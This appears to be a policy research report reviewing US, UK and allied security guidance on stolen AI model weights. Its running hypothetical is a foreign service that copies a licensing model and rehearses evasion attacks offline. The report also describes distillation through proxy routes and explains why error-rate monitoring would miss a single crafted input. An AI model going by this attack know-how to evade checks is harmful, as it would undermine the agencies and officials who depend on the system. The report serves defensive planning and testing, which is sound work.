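Much of the advice goes back to *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released in November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, according to *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, a consultation by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The guidelines are mainly for providers of AI systems, whether they host a model themselves or use one through an external interface (CISA, 2023). An agency that builds a licensing system on a public model is therefore a provider as well as a deployer.

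The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes a warning from the guidelines that attackers may reconstruct what a model does, or the data behind it, "by acquiring model weights". The warning identifies the weights as a target, but the harm it describes is copying the model, not attacking the original. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which published the guidelines in Australia, lists "extracting sensitive model information" as one effect of attacks on AI, alongside wrong classifications and unauthorised actions. In the export-licence case, the foreign service obtains this information as a step towards causing a wrong classification.

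*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) expands the parts of the guidelines that deal with deployment and operation. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with CISA, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The NCSC's *Machine learning principles* support the same guidelines and are for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system that includes machine learning. DSIT based a voluntary code of practice on the guidelines, and the European standards body ETSI based a standard on that code. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers readers to both the guidelines and the principles.

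Because these documents have so many sources in common, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. If several of them recommend protecting the weights, that is closer to one repeated recommendation than to several governments reaching the same conclusion independently.

Other countries have joined similar work, often led by Australia. In *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners including Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden advise organisations that use AI systems, and refer developers to the joint guidelines. NSA also drew on that advice. NSA and its allies later issued ten recommendations on protecting the data used to train and run AI. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* describes these as building on the joint advice of 2024.

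*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cyber risks, to AI. Seven of its nine authors worked on it at MITRE, including Marissa Dotter, who co-wrote the 2026 account of how ATLAS has grown. People who know ATLAS well are therefore helping to write NIST's advice.

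### Answers to the five questions

The table gives answers to all five questions for *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which has the fullest advice for deployers among these documents. The last column lists the closest passages in other advice, but it isn't complete, so a document's absence from a row doesn't mean "no".

| Question | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Closest passages in other advice |
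|---|---|---|
| Knowledge levels | No. NSA cites ATLAS on assessing threats but doesn't use the levels | NCSC recommends NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS as background on attacks |
| Weights as something to protect | Yes: "a particularly critical component to protect" | The joint guidelines warn of attackers "acquiring model weights"; NCSC calls models "crucial assets" |
| Stolen weights help attacks on the running system | No. NSA stresses the cost of producing the weights | NCSC warns that knowing a model's public parent can help an attacker "devise a transfer attack" |
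| Tests that assume the attacker has the weights | No. NSA recommends "adversarial testing" but doesn't specify the attacker's knowledge | NCSC recommends red teaming and automated tests |
| What to do after losing the weights | No. NSA covers blocking access and restoring earlier versions | NCSC has a principle on managing incidents; Megas and colleagues have tables on response and recovery |

An agency that cites NIST or ATLAS does not necessarily use the knowledge levels. NSA cites ATLAS and NIST's general framework for managing AI risks to support an instruction to "assess and document applicable threats", but it doesn't cite NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which defines the levels. A reader could follow the citation to ATLAS and find its entry on Full AI Model Access, but would have to recognise without help that it mattered.

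NCSC gives readers more direction. Its list of attacks that developers should know about links evasion to the ATLAS entry on crafting adversarial data, which leads to White-Box Optimization. No link in the list goes to Full AI Model Access. NCSC also links to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which lacks the narrower definition of white-box evasion that Vassilev and colleagues added in 2025.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) cites NIST's taxonomy in its guidance on AI supply chains and matches risks to it where possible. It wrote the guidance with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US, and they want readers to use those risks when deciding what to ask of vendors. But matching a risk to one of NIST's attacks doesn't necessarily specify the attacker's level of knowledge, because NIST has no separate identifier for white-box evasion.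 An agency could ask its contractor about evasion without either of them considering what the attacker knows.

Authors can also describe a well-informed attacker without using NIST's terms, and NCSC comes close to doing so.

### NSA's advice on protecting weights

NSA and its partners give detailed advice on preventing theft:

- **Access.** Only a few privileged users should be able to reach the weights, under two-person control, so that nobody can do it alone.
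- **Encryption.** Organisations should encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module, a device built to resist tampering.
- **Isolation.** The weights should be in a protected vault or in a separate, highly restricted part of the network.
- **Hardware.** Organisations should turn off communication features that a machine doesn't need, and guard against attacks that read its physical emissions.
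- **Interfaces.** Any interface that reaches the weights should make them hard to extract.

If the contractor in the export-licence case had followed this advice, the foreign service would have found it much harder to steal the file. One stolen employee account would not have been enough, and a copy of the encrypted file would have been useless without the key. NSA also advises organisations to consider security when they write contracts for AI systems, and the agency could have required these measures in its contract with the contractor.

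The advice on interfaces is less clear. NSA's example is to return only the data a task needs, in order to "inhibit model inversion", a term NCSC uses for extracting samples of the training data. Returning less data can also make it harder to work out the weights from a model's answers, but it does not stop an intruder from copying the weights file.

NSA explains the importance of the weights mainly by what went into them: computing power, training data that may be sensitive, and improvements to the training method. These are good reasons for a developer to guard its investment, but they are less persuasive to an agency that has cheaply adapted a public model. A foreign intelligence service might want that model because the agency relies on it, even if the agency had reasonably decided that the weights weren't worth much.

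NSA comes closest to planning for stolen weights when it recommends zero trust, an approach in which a network doesn't trust users or devices merely because they are already inside it. NSA says this approach "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". Applying the same assumption to the model would mean supposing that someone already has the weights and asking whether the system can still be relied on.

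NSA recommends finding intruders on the network quickly and containing them, blocking suspicious users and, in a major incident, cutting all incoming connections to the model. These measures can shut an intruder out of the contractor's server, but they can't recover weights that have already been copied. Cutting connections would block the front company's application, but it would also block every other applicant. The agency would eventually have to reopen its web form, and the front company could then apply.

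Several of NSA's other measures suit different incidents:

- Restoring the "last known good state" deals with tampering or a faulty update, as MITRE's similar advice does.
- Irretrievable deletion of models that are no longer needed leaves fewer copies to steal, but doesn't affect a copy that has already left.
- Alerts for frequent or repetitive inputs can expose an attacker who is experimenting on the running system. The foreign service experiments on its own computers.

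NSA also tells organisations to get a threat model from the system's main developer and use it to plan their defences. Deployers could hardly produce this information themselves. But the developer may be thinking of a competitor who wants to sell the model rather than a foreign service that wants to fool one particular customer. The export agency would therefore need to add the people who gain from a wrong licensing decision to the developer's list of threats.

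NSA's advice on testing has a similar problem. NSA recommends adversarial testing after any change to the model, penetration testing by outside experts before deployment, and a full evaluation before a new version goes live. An outside tester could satisfy the advice on penetration testing with only a login and a web address, or with the weights, the prompt and the filters. The results would mean very different things in each case, but NSA doesn't tell the agency deploying the model to record which files the tester had.

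NSA (2024) describes the advice as intended for defence contractors and the owners of National Security Systems, which are US government systems for work such as intelligence and military operations. The document itself addresses a wider group, especially organisations in "high-threat, high-value environments" that run models developed by others on their own premises or in private clouds. It excludes organisations that use AI systems deployed by others. An export agency that rented its model through a developer's interface would therefore not be covered, although theft of the weights from the developer could expose the agency to the same attack.

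NSA can defend the omissions because the document is 11 pages long and covers many kinds of system, and NSA tells readers to adapt the advice to their own threats. NSA may also give owners of classified systems advice that it doesn't publish. The public text shows only what an ordinary reader would learn from it, which may be less than NSA knows or tells its closest partners.

### NCSC's advice on what adversaries know

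NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning*, from August 2022, included a principle on what attackers can do with information about a system. In the current edition, NCSC calls this principle "Minimise an adversary's knowledge" and explains how an adversary can use that knowledge in an attack.

Its example resembles the export-licence case. An organisation fine-tunes an open-source model and makes this public. An attacker then takes the same parent model, develops an attack on a stand-in built from it, and uses the attack against the organisation. The attacker has the weights the organisation started from without having stolen anything. NCSC sees a similar risk for services built on a variant of an open-source language model.

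Of the advice considered here, this explains most clearly how having one model can help someone attack another. The argument applies even more strongly to a thief, who has the fine-tuned weights themselves.

But NCSC concludes from this that organisations should review what they release, including marketing material, privacy policies, academic papers and open-source code. Non-technical staff should learn to recognise information that needs a review. NCSC suggests comparing proposed releases with ATLAS cases in which attackers used public information, such as the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. Such a review might keep the name of the agency's parent model out of a press release, but it would not help once the model itself had been stolen.

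This advice is in some tension with Kerckhoffs's principle, but an organisation can follow both by keeping details secret to make attacks harder and still testing whether its system is safe when those details are known. The danger is treating secrecy as a reason to build weaker defences. NCSC says that a web-hosted system with public source code "may need more defensive measures" than a closed system behind a controlled interface, which is reasonable when money is limited. But if an agency built lighter defences because its model was closed, and someone then stole the model, its system would be about as exposed as the open one without having the extra protection.

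In its advice on securing development infrastructure, NCSC also wants organisations to understand the possible effects of having datasets and models stolen, including legal and reputational ones. It describes digital assets as an investment that thieves may want, and adds that manipulating those assets could affect how the system operates. This may suggest that theft damages only the investment and not the system, an impression NCSC partly corrects in a deployment principle headed "Protect information that could be used to attack your model".

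NCSC's advice on modelling threats is more useful for an agency that has lost control of its weights, because it starts from the model failing, whatever the cause. NCSC accepts that complete security is impossible. It asks designers to consider what would happen if the model's error rate rose sharply, and how they would notice, since they can't rely on the model to report its own mistakes. It also suggests controls outside the model, such as fixed if-then rules.

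The export agency could have a rule that sends every application for certain goods and destinations to an official, whatever the model's answer. A thief with the weights could not practise against that rule without obtaining it separately. The front company might still describe the goods misleadingly, so the rule would work best with information the applicant can't easily change, such as a customs record.

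Watching for a higher error rate would help much less, because the foreign service needs only one licence. Suppose the model handles 20,000 applications a year and wrongly passes 100 of them, an error rate of 0.5 per cent. One successful attack would make it 101, or 0.505 per cent, which nobody would notice. The agency could detect an attack this way only if it produced a large number of bad applications.

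NCSC encourages a "red teaming mindset" even where an organisation lacks the resources for a full exercise, and describes the attacks in NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS as a good foundation. It doesn't specify whether the red team should have the weights, but it does list free testing tools, including CleverHans, a software library for measuring how well models withstand adversarial examples. CleverHans includes gradient attacks such as the Fast Gradient Sign Method. A team that ran those attacks on its own classifier would be carrying out a white-box test. If the agency didn't recognise it as one, it could easily miss that the result shows how the model would fare against someone who had stolen it.

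NCSC has since published a paper meant to provide a common language for attacks on AI and to support threat modelling. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems* summarises the paper's seven classes of attack, which include model characterisation, model input manipulation and model hardware attacks. NCSC matches these to eight possible goals, such as reconnaissance, evading detection and extracting data. A planner can use this scheme to record what an attacker does and why, but would have to add what the attacker knows.

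Like NIST, NCSC separates attacks that exploit how a model works from broader cyberattacks, so a planner would again have to connect the theft of the weights with the attack that follows. According to Digital Watch, NCSC also says that machine-learning defences are often immature or not widely used. This is another reason for controls that work when the model fails.

### Copying a model through its answers

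In September 2026, NSA, CISA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation warned about distillation, a different way to copy what a model can do, in NSA's advisory on Chinese AI companies (2026). Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies name six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, and say the companies used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the small units of text that language models process, from American models.

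The companies spread their requests across developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers. They also used a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies report that some operations automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures.

Distillation doesn't give the copier the original weights. A developer can look for coordinated accounts to detect it, while encryption and access controls are more useful against someone trying to steal the weights.

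NSA and its partners present distillation as a threat to American technological leadership that lets the Chinese companies develop models faster and more cheaply. An attacker could also use a distilled model as a stand-in for the original when developing attacks. An agency that rents one of the affected models might therefore want to know whether attacks developed on the distilled model also work on its own system. The answer could vary a great deal, because attacks carry over unevenly between language models.

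### Running a model after someone has copied it

NSA doesn't explain how to recover from a theft of weights, but an agency could combine parts of the published advice into a plan, beginning with the records. NSA recommends logging the model's inputs and outputs and keeping the logs in storage that nobody can alter. If the contractor reported a theft, the export agency could work out the earliest date it might have happened and retrieve every application the model had passed since then.

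Officials would rarely have time to reread all the applications. As an invented example, suppose one of 10,000 applications came from the front company and officials can read 300. If they choose at random, they have a 3 per cent chance of including the right one. The agency could instead run all 10,000 through a different model that the thief has never had. Suppose this model flags 300 and has a 40 per cent chance of flagging the front company's application, because the attack may fool it too. Officials who read those 300 would be more than 13 times as likely to see the right application as if they had chosen at random, but they would still have to recognise the problem when they read it.

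The agency would then have to decide whether to keep using the copied model. NSA advises evaluating every new version before deployment, and that evaluation is a good time to test whether a replacement would resist the thief. The agency's testers have the same weights as the thief, so they can develop attacks on the old model and try them on its replacement. If most of the attacks still work, replacing the model has given little protection. Testers should also attack the replacement directly, since the thief might steal it too, or learn enough about it to adapt.

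While this work continues, the agency could send more applications to officials and add rules outside the model, as NCSC suggests for systems in general. Giving the model few permissions and checking its outputs before acting on them also limits the harm from an attack, whatever the attacker knows. If the stolen files included the prompt and filters, the agency should replace those too. The agency could prepare most of this before any theft, including contract terms requiring a contractor to report one.

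The Cyber AI Profile could include a plan like this. Megas and colleagues organise their draft by the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). Keeping the weights safe belongs mainly under Protect, while tracing suspicious applications and testing a replacement belong under Respond and Recover. A separate entry for stolen weights under Respond and Recover would make it clear to agencies that removing the intruder isn't enough.

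NIST could also connect such an entry to its own knowledge levels. In the November 2026 draft of the taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues say they intend it to inform other standards and future practice guides. The profile is still unfinished. Public comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments".

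## Whether agencies plan for such an adversary when they buy, approve and test AI systems

A US defence agency can't run an AI system until an official has authorised it. The authorisation process follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, which civilian agencies generally use too. Staff first rate the harm a system failure could cause as low, moderate or high. The rating determines the baseline, a starting list of security controls from NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. Staff adjust the list, put the controls in place and have an assessor check them. The authorising official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

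An agency could plan for a thief who has the weights at several points in this process. It could add the thief to its list of threats, require contractors to report lost files, or give the weights to its testers. Three documents help agencies apply the process to AI:

- Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, match threats from ATLAS to NIST's controls and suggest questions for assessors. MITRE published the report, which does not represent an official government position.
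- DoD (2025), the US Department of Defense, wrote a guide for the people who build, secure and authorise its AI systems. It covers systems that contractors run for the department.
- NIST (2026) outlined a draft overlay, which is a set of additions and adjustments to a baseline for a particular kind of system. This one is for agencies and companies that use predictive AI.

Defence agencies must follow the authorisation process, but these documents leave them a good deal of choice. DoD describes its guide as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each organisation decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. The table covers the same five questions for these documents as for the advisory ones.

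| Question | SAFE-AI | DoD guide | NIST draft overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge levels | Not used, apart from one mention of "black-box and white-box attacks" | Takes deployment threats from ATLAS, without levels | Cites NIST's taxonomy for types of attack, not for levels |
| Weights as something to protect | Yes. Assessors ask who can reach them | Yes, when an agency disposes of a system | Refers to "model artifacts"; the project's web page names weights |
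| Stolen weights help attacks on the running system | Partly. Details of a model's parameters may help adversaries craft attacks | Lists full model access and evasion as separate threats | Yes, for "information about the training model" |
| Tests that assume the attacker has the weights | No. The method is left blank | Leaves most details of testing to other manuals | No. The text on penetration testing is still to come |
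| What to do after losing the weights | No procedure, though some controls would help | Lists incident handling, but no steps for this case | No |

### Tracing full model access through SAFE-AI

An assessor of the export-licence system might use SAFE-AI to find controls for Full AI Model Access (AML.T0044). SAFE-AI includes this technique in its chart of ATLAS, but none of the 40 threats in its main table cites it. The table also doesn't cite collecting the model file, exfiltrating it by cyber means, crafting adversarial data or verifying an attack. It does cite evasion, so it covers the front company's final application but not the theft of the model or the rehearsal of the attack.

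The closest entry is "model exposure", in which attackers extract a trained model directly or learn enough to build an equivalent one. But the ATLAS technique that Kressel and colleagues cite for it is exfiltration through an inference API, which means copying the model through queries. An assessor who searched the table by ATLAS number would therefore miss the entry and its 15 controls, but would find them by reading the descriptions.

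The table groups these controls by purpose. The last column gives an assessment of their value after a theft, which SAFE-AI does not provide.

| Controls for model exposure | Purpose | Value once a thief has the weights |
|---|---|---|
| AC-03, AC-05, AC-06, AC-20, AC-24 | Limit who can reach the model | Protect a replacement model |
| CM-05, CM-07 | Limit changes to the system and remove functions it doesn't need | Protect a replacement model |
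| SC-04, SC-08, SC-39 | Stop leaks through shared resources, network traffic and other programs | Protect a replacement model |
| SC-12, SC-28 | Manage keys and protect stored files | Useful if the thief has an encrypted file but no key |
| AU-02, AU-03 | Record who opened the model, when, and what they did | Help to establish when the theft happened |
| SI-20 | Mark the model so that its owner can tell if it has left | May identify a copy that someone finds |

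Ten of the 15 controls only help to prevent another theft. The logging controls are useful because the export agency could use good logs to work out how far back to recheck its applications. Assessors are supposed to ask whether the logs are good enough to reconstruct an incident.

SI-20, which NIST calls "tainting", is the only one of the 15 controls designed to reveal that a model has left the agency. Kressel and colleagues leave the organisation to fill in how it taints its models. One method is to train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret input. If a suspicious model appears on a public website, the agency can send it the secret input and check for that answer. This could catch a thief who sells access to the model, but not the foreign service, because the agency cannot query the service's private copy.

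An agency may also never adopt SI-20. According to Kressel and colleagues, NIST's baseline for moderate-impact systems already includes 13 of their 15 controls, all except SI-20 and AC-24, which governs decisions about access requests. For a typical moderate-impact system, then, SAFE-AI's response to model exposure consists mostly of controls the agency should already have. These may be the right controls for preventing theft, but they do little once the model has been stolen.

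### Useful controls under other headings

SAFE-AI includes several controls that would help the export agency more, but it doesn't list them under model exposure. One of them, SR-08, covers agreements that require suppliers to report a compromise. Assessors ask whether the agency has such agreements for its AI models, and the sample answer is that vendors will notify it promptly. The export agency's whole response depends on its contractor telling it about the theft. But Kressel and colleagues link SR-08 to malicious or unvetted changes in the supply chain, so an agency could read it as a duty to report tampering and write a contract that doesn't mention copying.

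The entry on evasion lists monitoring accounts for unusual activity, detecting forbidden information and checking inputs. Monitoring is unlikely to catch the front company, which submits one ordinary-looking application. Kressel and colleagues acknowledge that carefully crafted inputs are difficult to prevent, and warn that attacks are possible if forms go "directly through without an IRS gatekeeper". They probably had the systems of the IRS, the US tax agency, in mind, because other passages deal with federal tax information. A thief can't use a copy of the model to rehearse against an official who reads each form. For altered documents, a related threat, Kressel and colleagues suggest that people check a sample of the system's decisions.

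In the entry on publicly available products, they also explain why exposure matters for evasion: details of a model's structure, parameters or decision-making may help adversaries craft more effective attacks. In the entry on model exposure, the only motives they give for the attacker are stolen intellectual property, unauthorised use and competitive advantage, so the entry an agency would consult about theft doesn't mention evasion.

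Kressel and colleagues use "loss of models" to mean destruction or corruption, not theft. The obvious remedy for destruction or corruption is a backup. A backup doesn't help after a theft, because the original file is still there, and it is one more copy to guard.

SAFE-AI identifies 100 controls that AI may affect, and none of them comes from NIST's incident-response family. SAFE-AI adds to agencies' existing controls, so they still have an incident plan. It also reproduces a separate CISA list for especially valuable government systems, which includes incident response and coordination with suppliers. But leaving the family out of the 100 implies that an agency can respond to an AI incident much as it would to any other. That is wrong for stolen weights, because removing the intruder doesn't recover the stolen copy.

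SAFE-AI leaves a similar gap in testing. It applies penetration testing to the infrastructure and software around a model but not to the model itself. For the model, assessors ask how the organisation evaluates "robustness against adversarial attacks", and the sample answer is that it does so regularly "by [methods]", with the methods left blank. As with NSA's advice on testing, an agency could satisfy this by testing the model through a web form or by running a test that uses the model's weights.

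### How the US defence department approves and tests models

DoD says its guide "heavily relies on ATLAS". The guide's table of threats to deployed systems has 23 entries, including Full Model Access, Extract Model, Train Proxy Model, Verify Attack and Evade Model. A defence agency that used this table would at least see full model access named as a threat, which SAFE-AI's main table omits.

The table gives one mitigation for all 23. Organisations must secure the system's environment through measures such as configuration control, cryptography, contingency planning and monitoring. DoD says this reduces the threat from "duplicating, degrading, or altering the AI system". These measures can prevent duplication but can't undo it. Listing the threats separately also hides how one leads to another. The foreign service uses full access to verify an attack and then to evade the model, so an agency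 that fails to prevent full access should worry more about evasion.

DoD requires an authority to operate, which is the formal permission to run a system, for the infrastructure that hosts an AI model but not for the model itself. Staff assess the model separately and add the evidence to the infrastructure's file, including where the model came from, how it was trained, and the results of scans and tests. Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorisation.

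This saves time, but the authorising official may never have seen the model attacked and has to rely on the test record. If the record shows only that the model passed a cybersecurity test, the official can't tell whether the tester had a login or the model's weights. DoD accepts that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough.

The problem is worse when a second organisation relies on the same file. DoD encourages this practice, which it calls reciprocity, to avoid repeating tests. Reviewers are supposed to check that the evidence meets the needs of the new use. Suppose a logistics office tests a model through its interface because its users are all trusted employees, and then an office that screens applications from the public wants to adopt the model. The second office faces a different attacker, but it can learn this from the file only if the first office recorded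 what its testers knew.

Reciprocity also applies to cloud services. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews cloud services for US agencies, and DoD accepts its authorisation for systems that hold public information. More sensitive systems need extra controls. An agency can therefore rely on a cloud provider's earlier review for much of its security, which makes sense for buildings, networks and encryption. But whether officials would notice an application that fools the model depends on the agency's own procedures, which a cloud provider cannot supply.

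The authorisation process gives officials a way to respond to stolen weights. DoD says that a system should need a new authorisation if its "risk posture" changes. Theft of the weights changes it, so an authorising official could reasonably demand new tests, more human review or a different model before allowing the system to continue. But the passage concerns adding models to a system, and an official might not think to apply it when the system itself looks unchanged.

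DoD says organisations must hold suppliers to the same security standards as the organisation that uses the system. It also recommends putting cybersecurity standards into contracts, and its controls for developing AI include agreements on notification. If the department ran the export-licence system, its contractor would have to protect the weights as carefully as the department did. Intelligence agencies should also assess whether a system gives US forces a technical advantage. If it does, the department's policies on critical technology and anti-tamper protection apply. Anti-tamper measures are meant to stop an adversary from extracting technology from captured equipment, so parts of the department have long planned for equipment falling into enemy hands. An agency whose weights have already been extracted also needs a plan for dealing with an adversary who has them.

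DoD's guide mentions weights by name when discussing disposal. Agencies that retire a system have to account for the model's data, weights and test results so that sensitive material doesn't leak. In the cloud, they can do this by destroying the encryption keys. So the department recognises weights as sensitive, but the guide is more specific about destroying them than about losing them.

### NIST's unfinished overlays

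NIST comes closest to connecting stolen information with later attacks. In its draft overlay, under a control on preventing exfiltration, NIST explains that losing information about a model can lead to "more sophisticated attacks" that stop the model from meeting its objectives. This would give an agency a reason to protect even a model with no commercial value.

The rest of the entry is narrower in scope. NIST lists attack identifiers from its own taxonomy beside each control, and those for exfiltration cover extraction and other privacy attacks but not evasion. NIST also says that protections during deployment should stop information from leaving "as a function of application usage", which describes someone who learns about the model by using it, rather than an intruder who copies the file without using the application.

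NIST also assumes that exfiltration may do less damage during development and training. That may be true of early experiments, but the finished weights are as useful to an attacker at the end of training as they are at the start of deployment.

The draft draws on one idea about attackers' knowledge, quoting the taxonomy's observation that "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". The quotation is about extracting data from a model, but the same reasoning applies to evasion. NIST could add the attacker's knowledge to each entry, next to the attack identifier. The entry for threat modelling already lists evasion, so NIST could use a note there to ask developers to consider an attacker who has the model's weights.

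Another control covers quality metrics, including a model's resilience against known attacks. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models that fall short of their own metrics. This could become a real test requirement, but a threshold is of little use unless it specifies what the attacker knows and can do. A model can easily meet a limit of 5 per cent successful attacks if the testers have ten queries and no other information, but it may be unable to meet the same limit if they have its weights and a month to work.

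One of the draft's two use cases resembles the export-licence system. A model screens CVs from members of the public, who may write them to suit the model. The organisation then updates the model based on who does well at interview. An applicant with a copy of the model could test different CVs in private, just as the foreign service tests applications. The example would be a good place for NIST to show how an organisation should respond when an applicant has such a copy.

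It still has time to do so. NIST planned to release a full draft by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June) and to finish the series in 2027. On 20 October 2026, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still had the January outline and no notice of a full draft. NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The page lists model weights among the components the overlays will address.

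NIST may put much of the detail on weights in a separate volume for developers, which it wants to build on its existing list of security-critical model files. Separate volumes make sense for a company that trains models. But an agency that fine-tunes a model is both a developer and a user, and it would need to read both volumes to connect the theft of weights with the attacks it enables.

### What public records can show

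Control catalogues show what agencies should consider, but better evidence of what they do would be a request for bids that requires testing by people who have the model's weights, a test report that states what information and access the testers had, or an audit in which the auditors asked for such a report.

The available records concern more basic problems. PubKGroup's *JAIC Has More Work To Do in Developing Artificial Intelligence Standards* reports a finding by the defence department's inspector general that components and contractors must implement security controls for AI. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) became part of a new office in 2022, so the finding predates the current guide and is not evidence of present practice. It does suggest that auditors were then asking whether controls existed at all, a much earlier step than asking which attacker they would stop.

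Federal News Network's *DoD CIO developing guidance for securing AI systems, data* makes a similar complaint, describing an overlay that the department's chief information officer had written for AI environments as "vague about what to look for". The 2025 guide is more specific about threats and controls, but its public text remains vague about what testers should know about a model.

Some of the missing detail may not be public. DoD refers readers to a *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation Guidebook* from June 2025 and to a website with instructions for assessing models, both of which require a government access card. Either could have testers assume that an adversary has the weights. Intelligence agencies and military commands may also have classified plans for this case, which they would have good reason not to publish, since a thief could use them to anticipate the response.

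Agencies must also follow White House memoranda, FedRAMP requirements and annual defence acts, and other governments have their own rules. Any of these could require something that SAFE-AI, the DoD guide and the draft overlay do not. Omissions in these three public documents are therefore weak evidence about what governments do as a whole, though they are stronger evidence about what a civilian official with no special access would learn from the documents.

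### Three explanations for the gap

There are at least three plausible reasons why these documents contain so little about running a model after its weights are stolen. Deployers may already assume that attackers have the weights, so a theft would not change their plans. They may treat securing the weights as the vendor's responsibility, or they may not have considered the matter. Each explanation would leave different evidence in an agency's files.

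| Explanation | What a test order would look like | What would happen after a reported theft |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers already assume the worst | Testers receive the weights, prompt and filters as a matter of course | Staff check that the original tests still apply |
| Deployers leave weights to the vendor | The agency accepts the vendor's own results | The vendor investigates and perhaps supplies a new model |
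| Deployers haven't considered it | Nothing about what the testers know | Staff close the case once the intruder is gone |

The public documents fit poorly with the first explanation, that agencies always assume attackers have the weights. If they did, assessors would have a standard question about whether the testers had them too. SAFE-AI has pages of questions about who can reach the model, but none about whether testers had the weights. DoD treats full access mainly as something that a secure environment will prevent. Its restricted test manuals could still show that its testers assume attackers have full access, and one published test plan that made this assumption would be stronger evidence for the explanation than general statements about preparing for sophisticated adversaries.

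The evidence that agencies rely on vendors is stronger. Kressel and colleagues call most controls for AI services "hybrid", meaning that the agency and the provider each carry out a part, and they want the agency to settle exactly who does what. NIST is writing a separate volume for developers, and DoD accepts some cloud approvals from FedRAMP. An agency that rents a model can't inspect or encrypt the weights, so it has to leave those tasks to someone else.

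The vendor can investigate if someone steals a rented model's weights, but only the agency can decide which applications to reread or which decisions to take away from the model. A contract written with this in mind would set a deadline for reporting a theft and say who pays for new tests. Agencies that use open-weight models can't rely on the vendor at all, because the vendor has given the weights to everyone.

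NIST and DoD have both considered stolen models, so the third explanation is too strong if it means that nobody has. NIST says that exfiltration can lead to better attacks, and DoD explicitly lists full access. Officials also have ways to learn about the subject. CDAO, the defence department's AI office, refers its programmes to NIST's frameworks for AI risk, and an earlier version of NIST's overlay project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, listed the taxonomy as a directly related publication.

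A narrower claim is more convincing: the people who write these documents have thought about how to prevent a theft and much less about what comes after it. This would explain why SAFE-AI treats the loss of a model as damage to the file and leaves incident response out of its 100 controls, and why the draft overlay warns about better attacks without calling for tests for them. Interviews could settle the question with fairly little effort. An auditor could tell ten agencies that a contractor had lost their weights the previous month, and ask each what it would do that afternoon. Agencies that had considered it would bring up past applications and new tests, while the others would probably focus on preventing another theft, for example by changing passwords.

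### Whether the levels would help

If agencies haven't planned for this attacker, NIST's attacker-knowledge levels might help them start. The best reason to use them is that an agency can test the same system at more than one level and see what a theft would change.

Suppose the export agency tests 50 applications that its model should flag. Testers with only the web form get 2 of them through, testers with the weights get 20 through, and testers with the weights, prompt and filters get 30 through. The agency now knows that losing the weights would raise the success rate from 4 to 40 per cent, and that losing the prompt and filters as well would raise it to 60 per cent. Replacing the prompt and filters after a theft is therefore probably worth the effort.

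These results can also guide spending. Suppose a foreign service will submit 10 such applications next year, and p is the chance that it steals the weights first. The expected number that get through is

10 × [0.04(1 − p) + 0.40p] = 0.4 + 3.6p

If p is the chance that the weights are stolen, a vault that stopped any theft would prevent 3.6p of these. Extra officials who caught half the bad applications would prevent 0.2 + 1.8p. If the two cost the same, the officials are the better investment when p is below about 11 per cent, and the vault is better above that. These numbers are invented, and a real agency would have to guess p. But an agency that had tested only with the weights would have the 40 per cent figure and not the 4 per cent one, so it couldn't make the comparison.

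The level of attacker knowledge that a test assumes also affects what the test requires. A tester using the web form needs a login, while one using the weights needs a copy of a sensitive file and may need a security clearance and a protected computer. If an outside company takes the file away, there is one more copy that could be stolen. An agency with 30 systems might reasonably give testers the weights only for the systems that a foreign government would most want to fool.

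One reason to always assume a white-box attacker is that the agency doesn't know how much its attacker knows. A plan that changes when the agency learns of a theft doesn't help if the theft goes undetected. Testing the system with the weights from the start doesn't depend on detecting a theft, and is also in line with Kerckhoffs's principle.

Another reason to require the weights in every test is that a manager who can choose the attacker's level has an incentive to choose the weakest. A black-box test costs less, takes less time and makes the system look safer, and the manager can defend the choice by pointing out that NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical. Requiring the weights also avoids some of the confusion over NIST's definitions, provided that the agency lists the files the testers should receive and doesn't just order a "white-box" test.

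However, a model will often fail when determined testers have full knowledge of it. If every system fails, the test doesn't help an official choose between them, and the official may get used to approving systems that fail. One remedy is to test the whole licensing process, not just the model. Testers would count how many bad applications still get a licence after the fixed rules and human checks, so a system could pass even if its model does badly alone. Testers should also try ordinary black-box searches on their copy, since these worked better than gradient-based attacks against some AI agents.

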